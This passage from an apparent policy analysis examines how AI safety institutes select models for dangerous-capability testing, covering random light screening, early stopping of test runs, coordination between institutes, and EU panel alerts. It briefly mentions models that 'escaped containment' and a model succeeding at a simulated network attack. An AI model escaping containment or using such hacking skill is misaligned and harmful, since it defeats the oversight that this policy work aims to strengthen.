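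Alternatively, it could test 20 of each type, choosing the mid-range and minor models at random. It would then find 10 + 1 + 0.2 = 11.2 dangerous models on average, which is only a small loss, but it would learn little more. About four times in five, the 20 tests of minor models will find nothing, and the estimated number of dangerous minor models will be zero. The rest of the time the estimate will be 40 or more. An evaluator that finds nothing can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of minor models are dangerous (1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14), which could still mean more than 100 of them.

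Light tests are a better use of the last 20. Suppose a light test takes a twentieth of the resources of a deep one, flags 80% of dangerous models, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. With the resources for 20 deep tests, the evaluator can run light tests on 200 randomly chosen minor models and deep tests on 10 of those flagged. If about 2 of the 200 models are dangerous, the light tests will flag about 1.6 of them and 9.9 harmless ones. Deep tests on 10 of these 11.5 flagged models will confirm about 1.4 dangerous ones. This raises the total to 10 + 1 + 1.4 = 12.4, slightly more than the evaluator would find by testing the top 60.

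Light tests are even more useful for mid-range models, because more of them are dangerous. The evaluator could lightly test all 180 and follow up on 16 flagged models, then use the remaining resources to lightly test 160 minor models and follow up on 7. This plan takes the same resources as 60 deep tests and finds about 18 dangerous models.

| Design | Dangerous models found | Share of minor models that could still be dangerous if none is found |
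|---|---|---|
| Deep tests of the top 60 | 12 | No limit |
| Deep tests of 20 of each type | 11.2 | 14% |
| 20 flagships, 20 mid-range, light tests of 200 minor models | 12.4 | about 2% |
| 20 flagships, light tests of all mid-range and 160 minor models | about 18 | about 3% |

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from light screening, and very little comes from random selection. Random selection is useful because it limits how wrong the evaluator can be about minor models. If 5% of them were dangerous instead of 1%, testing the top 60 would still find 12 dangerous models and would not reveal the difference. The design with 200 light tests would find between 15 and 16, and its results would show that minor models deserved more attention.

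These results depend heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the light test wrongly flagged 20% of harmless models, the 200 minor models would produce about 41 flags, and 10 follow-ups would confirm an average of only 0.4 dangerous models. The total found would be 11.4, fewer than testing the top 60 would find. The two approaches break even at a false-alarm rate of about 7%. Light tests for skills that harmless models also need, such as general biology or programming, could easily exceed that rate.

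The 2% and 3% limits in the table also assume that the evaluator knows its light test catches 80% of dangerous models. To know this, it would have to run a few deep tests on models that passed the light test.

### Stopping tests early

UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a free add-on the institute built for its testing software so that individual tests need fewer attempts. Testers usually decide in advance how many times a model will attempt each task. Optstop instead tracks the range in which the model's true score probably lies, both for each task and for groups of tasks. It stops when that range is narrow enough or when further attempts have stopped changing it.

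On public benchmarks, the tool saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs in nine settings without changing the conclusions. *Knowing When to Stop*, the accompanying paper, used 200 tasks with 10 attempts each, so these savings would reduce 2,000 runs to between 60 and 860. The benchmarks named in the post cover mathematics, science questions and writing, which all have short runs. Testers can run long simulated attacks only a handful of times, so there are fewer runs to cut, although each run saved is worth more.

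Stopping a test early is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds. Kimi K3, for example, completed UK AISI's long network attack in one of ten runs. Stopping after five runs would have had a 50% chance of missing that success, assuming it was equally likely to come on any run. The tool guards against this by requiring more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Cautious evaluators can also leave the tool in a mode that runs the full test and only reports what stopping early would have saved.

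The tool saves computing but not experts' time. If computing makes up 30% of the cost of a deep test, cutting it by 57% would stretch a budget for 60 tests to about 72. In the invented case, using the 12 extra tests on mid-range models would find about 0.6 additional dangerous models on average.

### Dividing the work between institutes

Several evaluators working from the same ranking will tend to test the same models. If three institutes with 60 tests each all tested the top 60 in the invented case, together they would still find 12 dangerous models. If they divided the work, they could test the 20 flagships and 160 of the mid-range models, and find 18.

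UK AISI already coordinates with other governments to some extent. It tested Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. In May 2026 it announced an agreement with Australia's institute to collaborate on good testing practice and share research findings, and in June it issued a joint statement with Germany. An international network of such bodies met in Seoul in July. None of these announcements mentions a rule about who tests which model.

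Some of the testing would divide naturally according to the access each body has. The EU's AI Office could take closed models whose developers refuse consent, UK AISI could take those of the companies it already works with, and smaller institutes and non-profits could take open-weight models. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes nine criteria for the related question of which bodies should design the tests. It suggests first identifying who is capable of the work and then who is suitable, taking conflicts of interest into account.

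Institutes can rely on one another's work only if they share results. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, argue that sharing would reduce duplication and keep institutes informed about models they can't access. They also note that companies may be less willing to agree to voluntary tests if the results will be shared more widely, and that governments may not want to share findings about cyberattacks with every member. Institutes could start with open-weight models, which they can test without a company's consent. They could also share only the list of models each has tested or plans to test, which would prevent most of the duplication while revealing much less.

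Some duplicate testing is worth keeping because it helps estimate how many dangerous models testers miss. Suppose two institutes independently test the same 20 flagship models. One finds 8 dangerous, the other finds 6, and 5 models are on both lists. The second institute found 5 of the first's 8, so it seems to catch about five in eight dangerous models. Its 6 finds would then be about five-eighths of the true total, which puts that total at about 9.6 (6 × 8/5). Together the institutes found 9, so they probably missed about one. As with the tax examiners, this method underestimates the misses if both institutes tend to miss the same dangerous models, for instance because both use the same simple scaffold.

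### Changing when a model qualifies for testing

In the earlier example of five small updates, a rule based on cumulative change would require two full assessments, while a rule based on single updates would require none. At four weeks each, the two assessments would take eight weeks of testing for one model. If developers had to wait for the results, those that update often would face most of the delay, so they have the most reason to object. An evaluator could reduce the testing by repeating deep tests only for skills in which the light tests show a change.

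Under US Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA has a leading role in setting the classified standard for hacking ability and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors, while government agencies would still make the final decision. Under the proposal, NIST would also publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive models early.

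According to the proposal, adding another assessor would take extra time and money, but this would be manageable because these centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts. Time may be the harder constraint, since the government has a model for at most 30 days. The centres don't rely on money from AI developers because their contracts restrict outside work. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

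The White House, which withheld the framework on national security grounds, might object to publishing even the criteria for partners. The proposal would also do little to expand coverage, because the scheme would remain voluntary and limited to hacking. It could, however, correct mistakes about which submitted models are dangerously good at hacking.

### Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

The EU has given outside experts a formal way to point out a model that the AI Office has overlooked. Its scientific panel, whose 60 members the Commission appointed in June 2026, can send the office a "qualified alert". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can do this when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable EU-level risk or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. After an alert,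 the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, require changes or designate the model as posing systemic risk.

This procedure could fix some of the worst gaps in selecting models by compute, developer consent or general rank. A panel member who noticed a model with unusual hacking skills could raise it even if it was trained with little compute, and the developer would have no veto. But the procedure covers only general-purpose models, so it would presumably exclude a protein model.

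An alert needs at least a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all 60 members take part. The implementing regulation, on EUR-Lex, gives the possible consequences for the developer as the reason. The rule protects companies from a few members with a grudge, but it makes alerts slow for a model whose weights will be released in two weeks. The alert must also include the provider's contact details, which would be difficult to find for an anonymous model like Ox Alpha. If a third of the members support it, the panel can instead ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse.

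The panel has started by contributing questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The questions were sensible after the summer's incidents, but independent testers already examine these two developers most. The Commission's account of the meeting, held on 23 November, mentions no qualified alert.

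Some campaigners think the larger problem is what the AI Office does with the information it receives. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The groups want the office to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want it to check developers' declarations about compute and test results. Those checks would make exemptions for supposedly similar models more trustworthy, but the office's safety unit of about 40 people would have to find time to do them.

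An alert system needs people to keep watch. The panel could make its own system less work to run by asking evaluators to send it the results of random light tests. Members would then have evidence about obscure models as well as news reports about famous ones.

### Publishing the rules without helping people evade them

If evaluators published their selection criteria, readers could tell whether a model with no report failed to meet them or qualified and still went untested. Small developers would know whether to apply. Adan and colleagues list the question of which models should be tested among the things institutes could share with one another at very low risk, though sharing it with the public would go further.

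The usual objection to publishing selection rules is that developers could then evade them. A developer that knew testing started at a certain amount of training compute could stop just below it and improve the model by other means. If it knew that evaluators used published hacking scores, it could leave those scores out of its launch table. Keeping the exact thresholds secret makes evasion harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the evaluator follows its own rules.

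Evaluators can safely announce that they choose a share of models at random, because knowing this doesn't help a developer avoid selection. An evaluator could keep the test questions secret but publish the list of eligible models and each one's chance of selection, then draw from it using the numbers from a public lottery. Anyone could check that the draw was fair, and no change to a model's compute or benchmark scores would take it off the list.

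Developers could still try to keep a model off the list, for example by using it only internally or releasing it under another name. The list should include anonymous models and derivatives above a certain number of downloads. The evaluator should also draw the sample after release and test closed models through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer can't prepare a special version.

The deterrent effect depends on the odds of selection. With 20 deep tests for 800 minor models, each model has a one in 40 chance of being selected, which a careless developer could ignore. With 200 light tests, the chance is one in four, and a developer that released four minor models in a year would face about a 68% chance that at least one was tested (1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68).
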